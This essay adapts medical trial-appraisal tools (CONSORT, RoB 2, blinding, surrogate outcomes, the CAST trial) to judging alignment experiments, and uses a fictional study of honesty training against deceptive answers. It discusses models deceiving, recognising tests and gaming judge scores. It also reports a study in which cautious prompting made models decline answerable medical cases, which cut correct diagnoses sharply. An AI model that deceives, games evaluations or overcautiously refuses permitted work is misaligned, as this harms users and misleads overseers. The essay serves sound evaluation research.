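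As with drugs, some harms don't require a committee's review. If the treated model breaks into another company's computers even once, the developer's own staff should halt the release that day. The committee is needed for harms that also occur with the old model, such as false answers that mislead users, because only a comparison of the two models can show that something has changed.

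## Judging a finished paper: risk-of-bias tools and reporting checklists

Most people who judge an experiment had no part in it and have only the published paper to go on. In medicine, these readers have two kinds of tools. They can use a reporting checklist to check whether the paper states what the researchers did, and a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether what the researchers did could have distorted the result. If the fictional team writes that its graders knew which copy produced each answer, it has fully reported its blinding, but its result is still open to observer bias. If it writes nothing about blinding, readers can't tell whether the graders were blind.

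### CONSORT, 1996 to 2025

The main reporting checklist for randomised trials is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It first appeared in 1996, and its organisers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the latest version, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other methodologists, and then discussed the results with 30 experts. The checklist now has 30 items. Those on allocation and blinding ask authors to state:

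- who generated the random sequence, and how
- any restriction on it, such as the block size
- how the trial hid the sequence until each assignment
- whether the people who enrolled or assigned patients could see the sequence
- who was blind after assignment, for example patients, carers, assessors or analysts
- how the trial kept them blind, and how similar the treatments were

Writing only "double-blind" does not satisfy the fifth item, because authors have to name the groups that were blinded. The 2025 version also covers how the researchers handled missing data.

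Reporting is better in journals that endorse CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which papers in endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. They concede that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause. Endorsing journals may attract more careful researchers. Endorsement doesn't guarantee compliance either, since *COMPare* found noncompliance when it checked five journals that had all endorsed CONSORT.

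Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to assess quality. If papers were scored by the number of items completed, a team would earn points for openly describing bad methods.

### RoB 2

Cochrane introduced its risk-of-bias tool in 2008 and replaced it with RoB 2 in 2019. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. Earlier tools rated a study's "quality", which could include matters that do not bias a result, such as whether the researchers had calculated a sample size. RoB 2 covers five domains:

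1. The randomisation process, including allocation concealment.
2. Deviations from the intended treatments, such as extra care for one group.
3. Missing outcome data.
4. Measurement of the outcome.
5. Selection of the reported result from several measurements or analyses.

Funding is not one of the five domains in RoB 2, although industry-funded trials showed more observer bias in Salazar's data. Sterne and colleagues left it out because they expected a sponsor's influence to cause bias through one of those domains.

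Within each domain, the reader answers signalling questions, which are fairly factual, with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". The answers lead to a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, set out the steps. For measurement, they are roughly:

1. Was the method of measurement unsuitable, or could it have differed between the groups? If so, the risk is high. For instance, a drug that causes headaches may lead to more brain scans, which find more harmless tumours even though the drug causes none.
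2. Did the assessors know the treatment? If not, the risk is low.
3. If they did, could this have influenced their assessment? For deaths the answer is usually no, and the risk is low.
4. If it could have, is it likely that it did? If not, the rating is "some concerns". If it is likely, or the paper gives no information, the risk is high.

The first step covers how well the researchers measured their chosen outcome. It does not cover whether they chose a sensible one.

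The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain ratings, because careful randomisation can't make up for biased assessment. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also add up to high risk. Readers may override the proposed ratings if they explain why.

RoB 2 rates one result at a time because the risk of bias can vary within a trial. In the CSAW shoulder trial, for example, patients scored their own pain and function, so they were the outcome assessors. The patients who had no treatment knew it, so the comparison between surgery and no treatment raises at least some concerns about measurement. The comparison between surgery and sham surgery doesn't have this problem if the blinding held.

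### How well readers agree

People who apply RoB 2 to the same result often disagree. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters independently assess one result from each of 70 trials. They measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

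Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. It was 0.16 for the overall rating, which would mean that two raters agreed about half the time if chance alone produced 40% agreement. Agreement was better on randomisation (0.45), but barely better than chance on deviations from the intended treatment when raters assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment (0.04).

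In a much larger study, *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors*, Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues examined 8,656 ratings of assessor blinding that Cochrane reviewers had made with the original tool. They compared the ratings with the reasons written beside them and found that 1,909 (22%) were unjustified under Cochrane's handbook. Of the 3,374 low-risk ratings, 38% were unjustified, compared with 14% of the high-risk ratings and 11% of the unclear ones. Nearly all the unjustified low-risk ratings should have been "unclear", so the reviewers had mostly given trials the benefit of the doubt.

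Barcot and colleagues checked the ratings against the reviewers' comments, not the trials themselves, so some of the 22% may be correct ratings with poor comments. Even so, the errors weaken the ROBES results on blinding, which depended on similar ratings.

Raters also disagree about what to conclude when a paper leaves out information. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports an overall kappa of 0.02 for 108 physiotherapy trials that both groups rated with the original tool. The main disagreement was over 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers rated as high risk and the external reviewers rated as unclear. Agreement is better where the handbook's instructions require less judgement. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares ratings of the same trials in different reviews, and reports a kappa of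 0.82 for allocation concealment and 0.53 for assessor blinding.

Written instructions seem to help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues report spending about 40 hours practising and writing instructions for one review. After that, kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.11 for the first five studies and 0.42 for the other 11, and the time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Sixteen studies are too few to be sure of the improvement, but an AI conference that adopted signalling questions would be wise to publish worked examples with them.

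A simpler tool might also help. Wang and colleagues argue that complex tools are less reliable, and have developed ROBUST-RCT as an alternative. It has six core items, and for each one the rater first records what happened in the trial and then judges the risk of bias. Raters who disagree can therefore see whether they disagree about what happened or about the risk it creates.

Language models have had limited success as raters so far. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports limited agreement between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors who applied RoB 2. However, ChatGPT-4o is far behind current models, and the human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging it.

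### Guidelines for AI experiments

AI research has its own reporting guidelines, but the three main sets cover other kinds of experiment. The newest, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), describes the two older sets and adds 33 guidelines for trials with human participants.

| Guideline | Experiments it covers | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
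| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Clinical trials of treatments that use AI | The version of the algorithm, and how people worked with it |
| STREAM (2025) | Benchmark tests of models, at first for chemical and biological threats | Enough detail to reproduce the test and compare it with others |
| The 33 guidelines (2026) | Trials that randomly give people access to an AI system | A fixed model version, and checks for people in the control group who use AI anyway |

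The 33 guidelines would suit the company that randomises its programmers to work with or without a coding assistant. They set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims. They also distinguish between disclosing a practice, sharing the materials, and having an independent party verify them. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

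None of the three is meant for an experiment that trains copies of a model in different ways and compares their behavior. STREAM is closest because it deals with a model's outputs. But a team could describe its benchmark fully and still have given one training method five attempts and the other only one. Vaccaro's preregistration template covers more of these choices, but it is for planning an experiment rather than judging a finished paper.

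### Questions for an alignment paper

The five RoB 2 domains can be adapted to alignment research with a few questions each.

| Domain | Questions |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | Did the models start from the same base model and get the same prompts? If people chose seeds or planned attacks, did they do so before they could know which model would get them? |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Did the engineers treat all runs alike, including reruns and tuning? Could one model have recognised the test more often than the other? |
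| Missing outcomes | Did every planned answer get a verdict? If not, how many are missing for each model, and why? Could deceptive answers have been more likely to go missing? |
| Measurement | Did the same judge grade both models under the same instructions? Could the judge, or anyone who rechecked its verdicts, tell which model wrote an answer? Did the judge's model family also supply the training data? |
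| Selection of the reported result | Did the team fix its analysis before it saw results by group? Does the paper report every seed, checkpoint and version of the judge's instructions that the team tried? |

Suppose the fictional team publishes its original result of 150 deceptive answers from the untreated copy and 90 from the treated one. This time the team also discloses that it trained the treated copy with five seeds and reported the best, and that it set up the LLM judge that graded the answers. It dropped 40 of the 1,000 outputs as malformed without saying which copy produced them, and it did not register a plan.

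The risk of bias from **randomisation** is low. Both copies started from the same model and got the same 500 prompts, so nobody could give the treated copy an easier test. The seed was chosen after training, so that choice belongs under selection of the reported result.

The rating for **deviations** is "some concerns" because the engineers knew which copy was which, and the paper does not mention reruns or whether either copy recognised the test. The copies could have differed in these respects, though nothing suggests that they did. The lack of a sham copy doesn't affect this rating, because comparing honesty training with no training is legitimate.

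The fictional paper is rated "some concerns" for **missing outcomes**. The team dropped 4% of the outputs, and trial researchers traditionally regard less than 5% as small, but Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, reject any such threshold. In their example, 18 of the 900 patients with known outcomes have died, which is 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing patients have died too, the true figure is 3.8%. In the fictional paper, the 40 dropped outputs equal two-thirds of the gain of 60. If they all came from the treated copy and were all deceptive, its count would be 130 and the gain would shrink to 20, which could be due to chance. The rating is not worse because the dropped outputs were malformed, which probably has more to do with formatting than with deception.

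**The risk of bias in measurement is high.** The team wrote the judge's instructions and wanted the training to succeed. The paper doesn't report whether the judge saw any labels, or whether anyone who knew which copy each verdict concerned rechecked it. RoB 2's default rating is high risk when a paper gives no information on whether the assessors knew the treatment or whether knowing it affected their assessments. If the team did hide the labels, it could improve this rating by reporting that.

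**Selection of the reported result** is at high risk of bias because the team chose the seed by looking at the results. If runs vary as much as in the earlier example, reporting the best of five overstates the method's performance by about 17 answers. The missing plan alone would have led to a rating of only "some concerns."

The overall rating is therefore high risk. A reader can roughly estimate the size of the bias here, although RoB 2 doesn't. The choice of seed accounts for about 17 answers and the dropped outputs for up to 40, so in the worst case they together explain about 57 of the 60.

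Another result in the same paper might deserve a better rating. Suppose the team also reports that the treated copy passes as many programming tests as the untreated one. A program checks the code, and the team chose the seed based on its deception score, not its programming score. If no test results are missing and nobody corrected the tests selectively, this result might earn a rating of "some concerns".

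The team could repair much of the main result by reporting the average of all five runs, rerunning the prompts that gave malformed outputs, and having every answer graded blind. But it can't register a plan after seeing the results, so the rating would still be "some concerns" at best. To get a low-risk rating, it would need to register a plan and then run a new experiment.

### When the checklist becomes the target

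If conferences required these questions, authors would have a reason to produce acceptable answers whether or not the experiment had improved. The use of RoB 2 shows how this can happen. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 208 published reviews. The researchers could not assess whether 34% of the reviews had followed the guidance, in some cases because the reviewers said they had used RoB 2 but had used the old tool. In another study, of 267 reviews, 82% had rated whole trials rather than single results. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) reports that low-quality reviews were more likely to depart from the guidance. Confusion probably explains much of this, since the tool is hard to use, but readers would still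 have thought that the reviewers had applied RoB 2 properly.

People who know how a tool works can also see which answer leads to a better rating. In their own review, D'Souza and colleagues usually answered "no" or "probably no" to questions about deviations from the intended treatment, because "no information" would have ruled out a low-risk rating. They published sensible reasons for this choice, but authors rating their own paper could make the same choice without a sensible reason.

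An alignment team could comply in a similarly empty way if it truthfully reported that its LLM judge never saw the models' names but left out that the engineers who rechecked the judge's verdicts did. A language model can also write plausible answers to a checklist in seconds, so a completed form is weak evidence that anyone thought about the questions.

Conferences can make this harder by asking for evidence, such as the files exactly as the graders received them and a log showing when the key holder revealed the groups. Reviewers should answer the risk-of-bias questions themselves, preferably before they see the results, as the raters did in Hróbjartsson's 2012 review. Doing this for every paper would take a lot of staff time. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites a team that needed almost six hours of it per study to apply RoB 2. At that rate, 1,000 papers would take about 6,000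 hours. Checking a random tenth would take about 600, and no author would know in advance which papers the reviewers would check.

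## What blinding cannot supply: an agreed outcome

The fictional team could follow every procedure described so far and still be wrong about its training. Blinding removes errors that come from knowing which group an answer belongs to, but it doesn't correct a faulty scoring rule, because blind graders apply the same rule to both groups.

Suppose the grading instructions define a deceptive answer as one that makes a firm claim without admitting any doubt, and two blind graders judge all 1,000 answers and never disagree. Suppose also that somebody could see which answers were really deceptive, meaning the model had the right information and gave a false answer anyway.

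| | Untreated copy | Treated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both graders marked as deceptive | 150 | 90 |
| Really deceptive among these | 30 | 18 |
| Answers both graders passed | 350 | 410 |
| Really deceptive among these | 70 | 82 |
| Really deceptive in total | 100 | 100 |

The training taught the model to express doubt and changed nothing else. One in five answers is deceptive, both among those the graders marked and among those they didn't, so their verdicts carry no information about deception. Yet the graders agree perfectly (kappa = 1), and the odds ratio is still 0.51. A reader using RoB 2, which doesn't cover the choice of outcome, might well rate the result as having a low risk of bias.

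A faulty rule does not always spoil a comparison. If the graders wrongly marked another 20 harmless answers from each copy, the counts would be 170 and 110, and the gain would still be 60. The rule spoils the comparison when the treatment changes what the rule counts by mistake, which in this example is a confident tone.

### How medicine agrees on outcomes

Medical researchers can often measure outcomes that hardly anyone disputes are bad, such as death or losing the ability to walk. In the MR CLEAN trial, for example, researchers rated stroke patients on a scale from "no symptoms" to "dead". Readers will accept the order of that scale even if they would have scored a few patients differently.

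Most diseases also have many lesser outcomes, and researchers have to choose among them. A core outcome set settles part of this choice. Rhodes, Williamson and Florez (2024), in *The relevance of core outcome sets to clinical guideline development*, describe it as an agreed minimum that trials of a given condition should measure and report. Researchers can still measure other things. The COMET initiative promotes these sets and keeps a database of studies about them. According to *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake*, patients should help to develop each set, along with clinicians and researchers.

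A core outcome set records a decision about which outcomes matter. It can't show that a convenient measurement predicts those outcomes. Researchers need that evidence whenever they use a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition, in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. These trials are typically smaller and shorter than others, so they reveal less about harm.

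Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test. If two treatments have the same effect on the surrogate, they should also have the same effect on the true outcome, and if they differ on one they should differ on the other. To achieve this, he required two things:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))  (no bypass)

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)  (prediction)

If the true outcome is death, λ is the death rate at time t, x is the treatment, and S(t) is the surrogate's history up to time t. "No bypass" means that, for patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate doesn't depend on the treatment. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also poisons the liver would break this rule. "Prediction" means that the surrogate history helps predict a patient's risk of death.

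The fictional graders' verdicts satisfy the no-bypass rule because the rate of real deception is 20% for both copies, whatever the verdict. But that also means the verdicts don't predict real deception.

Prentice also warned that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

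### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which studies had linked to a fourfold higher death rate. During the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats. DeMets and Friedman recall in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* a widespread belief that such drugs must save lives, although earlier trials had not shown it. The trial (CAST) tested this belief with those two drugs and a third, moricizine.

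Every patient first took one or more of the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had passed this stage by the end of March 1989. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient the trial randomised.

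The investigators planned a one-sided test, for benefit only, because they were not trying to prove harm. Before the first patient enrolled, the data monitoring committee demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm.

The committee also chose to see the results with the treatments coded. In September 1988 it saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". These were only about 5% of the deaths the investigators expected, so the members stayed blind and made no recommendation. The figures had crossed the boundary for harm, but some deaths had not yet reached the database. Including them would have made the count 10 against 22, which was inside the boundary.

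As the gap kept growing, the committee broke the codes in March 1989 and the next month recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. On those two drugs, 56 of 730 patients had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The final figures, which included late reports and patients revived after cardiac arrest, were 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

Moricizine continued in a second trial, which now also had a placebo group during the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks there were 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo. In July 1991 the committee recommended ending that trial too.

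Extra heartbeats predicted death, as Prentice's test requires, but the drugs evidently raised the risk of death in some other way. A double-blind trial that counted extra heartbeats would have been a great success, and its outcome would even have been objective, since a portable recorder detects the beats. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the report on the final figures, found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or several other non-fatal events, so these milder problems gave no warning either. The report could not explain the deaths.

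Medicine now has a rough scale of evidence for surrogates, set out in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*. A plausible mechanism is the weakest kind. Better evidence comes from studies in which patients with a worse surrogate also fare worse. The best comes from randomised trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. Before CAST, heart specialists had a mechanism and a strong association.

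Researchers often still have no more than that. The same review looked at 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the English health service on what to fund. Only 11 had support from randomised trials, and 7 had no evidence at all. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports a similar gap in the United States, where Joshua Wallach's team found no meta-analysis of trials for 59% of the surrogate markers it checked for chronic diseases other than cancer. So medical researchers agree much more on final outcomes than on surrogates for them, but they can check a doubtful surrogate by following patients for longer, as CAST did.

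### What alignment research lacks

Clinical researchers can settle an argument about a measure by counting deaths, but alignment researchers have no comparable event that shows a model is aligned. If a model has worked for a year without a serious incident, it may be trustworthy, or it may not yet have had an opportunity to do serious harm. People also disagree about which behaviour is better, so some would call a model that refuses a third of its tasks safe, while others would call it broken.

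The most serious gap is between behaviour in tests and the rare, high-stakes behaviour that people worry about most. The best evidence for using test scores as a surrogate outcome would come from many training methods whose effects on both test scores and disasters were known. Nobody has such data, and collecting it would mean letting disasters happen.

Larger tests help less than one might hope. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n independent prompts, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about

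3 / n

For 500 prompts this is 0.6%. A model with that rate would give 60,000 dangerous answers in ten million conversations. The 0.6% holds only if the prompts resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful. A team could usefully check its tests against more common harms, such as false answers that users complain about, but in CAST the non-fatal events gave no indication of the fatal ones.

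Models also change too quickly for any such check to stay current. A surrogate validated for one drug may fail for another, and applying "honesty training" to a new base model is in effect giving a new treatment to a new kind of patient.

| Patients | Models | What follows for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Can say whether they feel better | May describe themselves however training has taught them to | The subject's own report can't settle the outcome |
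| Differ from one another | Are identical if they are copies | 500 answers from one copy describe one subject, so a claim about a method needs several runs and base models |
| Remember earlier treatment | Can restart from the same state | The team can give one prompt under both conditions |
| Take drugs that cannot adapt to the measurement | May have trained on the score itself | The score can improve while the behaviour does not |
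| Bear most of a drug's harm themselves | Mostly harm other people | Watching the subject is not enough |
| Have bodies that hardly change between trials | Change with each release | Old evidence about a measure expires |

### A safer score and fewer correct diagnoses

Medical AI provides an example of the fourth row. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue that an LLM judge becomes part of the treatment once a team uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model. The team then keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including errors the judge misses. They describe software that writes up a doctor's consultation but omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's instructions don't cover follow-up advice, the note passes, and tuning the software on such scores may make the omission more common.

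Agreement with doctors does not rule this out. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed a case in which 5 of 100 notes are unsafe. The judge misses all five and wrongly flags five others, yet it agrees with the doctors on 90% of the notes.

One of their real examples is a prompt that reduced "unsafe overconfidence" by 24.7 percentage points but also reduced correct diagnoses. The example comes from *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026). Four language models answered 300 medical questions each, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to list the available and missing evidence and to avoid a firm diagnosis if the information was insufficient. Many of the questions had details removed. An LLM judge found unsafe overconfidence in 592 of 1,200 answers with the ordinary prompt (49.3%) and in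 296 with the cautious one (24.7%).

The outcome counted declining to answer as safe, even when the model had enough information to answer. A model that declined every case could have scored nearly perfectly. Afrasyab therefore tested the models on 330 other cases that contained all the necessary information. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost 2 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 58, falling from 75% to 17%. A single LLM judge scored these diagnoses and no doctor checked them, so the exact figures are provisional.

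Observer bias does not seem to be the main problem here. The cautious prompt made the models use distinctive headings, so the judge could have recognised the treatment and rewarded it. But when Afrasyab kept the headings and told the models to commit to a diagnosis, the judge called 79.8% of the answers unsafe, so it was responding to their content. A blind judge with the same instructions would also have mistakenly treated every refusal as a success. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) similarly criticises earlier abstention benchmarks, which mostly assume that a model should decline to answer when information is missing and don't explicitly test whether it can tell when an answer is still possible.

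The measured safety gain also depended on the judge. It was smaller, at 13.1 points, when a judge from another company rated the same answers. Doctors blinded to the prompt and to both judges' verdicts reviewed 46 answers that the original judge had rated unsafe and the second judge had rated safe. The two doctors whose ratings Afrasyab considered reliable agreed with the second judge every time, so the smaller gain is probably more accurate.

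Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing any judge-driven change on a sealed set of cases, with independent assessors who don't know which version they are grading. They also recommend assessing harms separately. Blind assessors who looked only for overconfidence would have missed the lost diagnoses, but a separate assessment of harms would have exposed them.

### Harms missing from the list

A test can also omit a harm. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) objects to claims that automated attacks on a model can replace human testers. Automated attackers search a benchmark's list of harms faster than people do, but a more thorough search won't reveal that the list is incomplete.

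Medicine has made similar mistakes. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors learned about doses and side effects mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. Blinding the people who read the devices would not have corrected these readings.

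In a small demonstration, Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in five other languages. A classifier found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 in the other languages (9.3%), so the model would have had a perfect score on a blind, preregistered test in English. No native speaker checked the machine translations or the classifier's verdicts, so some of the 35 may be errors. Because the requests were the same in every language, the experiment found a missing group of users, like the women in the drug trials, but no new kind of harm.

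### Does blinding still help when people dispute the outcome?

Psychiatrists and pain researchers run blinded trials without a blood test for depression or pain, so one could reasonably argue that alignment researchers don't need a settled outcome either. Suppose each copy of the fictional model gives 60 answers that are literally true but misleading, and people disagree about whether these count as deceptive. A grader who knows which copy is which can count the untreated copy's 60 and excuse the treated copy's 60. Each verdict is defensible under some definition, but together they create a gap of 60 between copies that gave the same number of misleading answers. Blinded graders can't favor one copy in this way. The more room the definition leaves, the more a biased grader could exploit it, although medical studies have not shown that bias grows with subjectivity.

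However, psychiatry and pain research can rely on the patient's own report, and alignment research has no equivalent authority. Nobody is in a better position than the patient to know whether the pain has eased. Blinding is also often incomplete in pain research. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, which reviewed physical, psychological and self-management treatments for pain, found that only 3% of trials reported blinding the people who gave the treatment. So the comparison with these fields supports blinding the graders, but gives no reason to think that their verdicts measure the right thing.

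Some alignment tests have a known right answer because the researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves, as in auditing games. Nobody can dispute whether an investigator found it. But success shows only that a method detects faults of the kind researchers plant. Faults that arise during ordinary training may leave different traces, and few confirmed cases are available for comparison. Prentice's warning applies here too, since a detector that works for one way of producing a fault need not work for another.

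A more distinctive advantage of AI experiments is that researchers can keep every answer and grade it again. If they decide in two years that a true but misleading answer counts as deception, they can apply the new definition to the old answers in an afternoon. Medical researchers can't go back and ask the patients in an old trial a question nobody thought of at the time. Alignment teams should therefore store complete transcripts. If they do, disagreement about outcomes will set them back less than it would a drug company.

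Regrading cannot reveal behaviour that the prompts gave the model no chance to show. When a second judge regraded the same answers in Afrasyab's study, the measured safety gain fell by nearly half. But to measure the lost diagnoses, Afrasyab needed more cases in which a diagnosis was possible. As with any other choice in the analysis, the team should fix a new definition of the outcome before learning which group each answer came from, and report the results under the old definition too.

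### The medical case against blinding everyone

Even in medicine, where outcomes are more settled, some researchers think blinding can make a trial less useful. In *Fool's gold?*, Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) point out that blinding discourages patients from joining, since many want to know what they are taking. It can also put them at risk. In a trial of a clotting treatment for women bleeding heavily after childbirth, doctors had to wait 15 minutes after giving the treatment or placebo before they could try anything new, purely to protect the blinding.

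They also argue that blinding can change the question a trial answers. Someone choosing an acne cream in a pharmacy sees the brands, and the brand may affect how faithfully they use it. A blinded trial removes this influence, although it is present whenever people buy the product. *Pure intervention effect or effect in routine health care* goes further and classes double-blind trials as invalid for measuring how well a treatment works in ordinary care. That seems too strong, because a health service still needs to know whether the active ingredient has any effect before it pays for the brand.

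These objections are to blinding patients and clinicians. Anand and colleagues still recommend concealed allocation and, where possible, blinded outcome assessment, and Monaghan and colleagues note that most other recent critics of blinding don't object to blinding assessors either. The argument about ordinary care also applies to blinding a model. If the fictional team tells both copies that every prompt is a test, it gets a fair comparison, but under conditions that users will never create. Blinding the graders avoids this problem because users never see the grading, and it doesn't hold up anyone's treatment.
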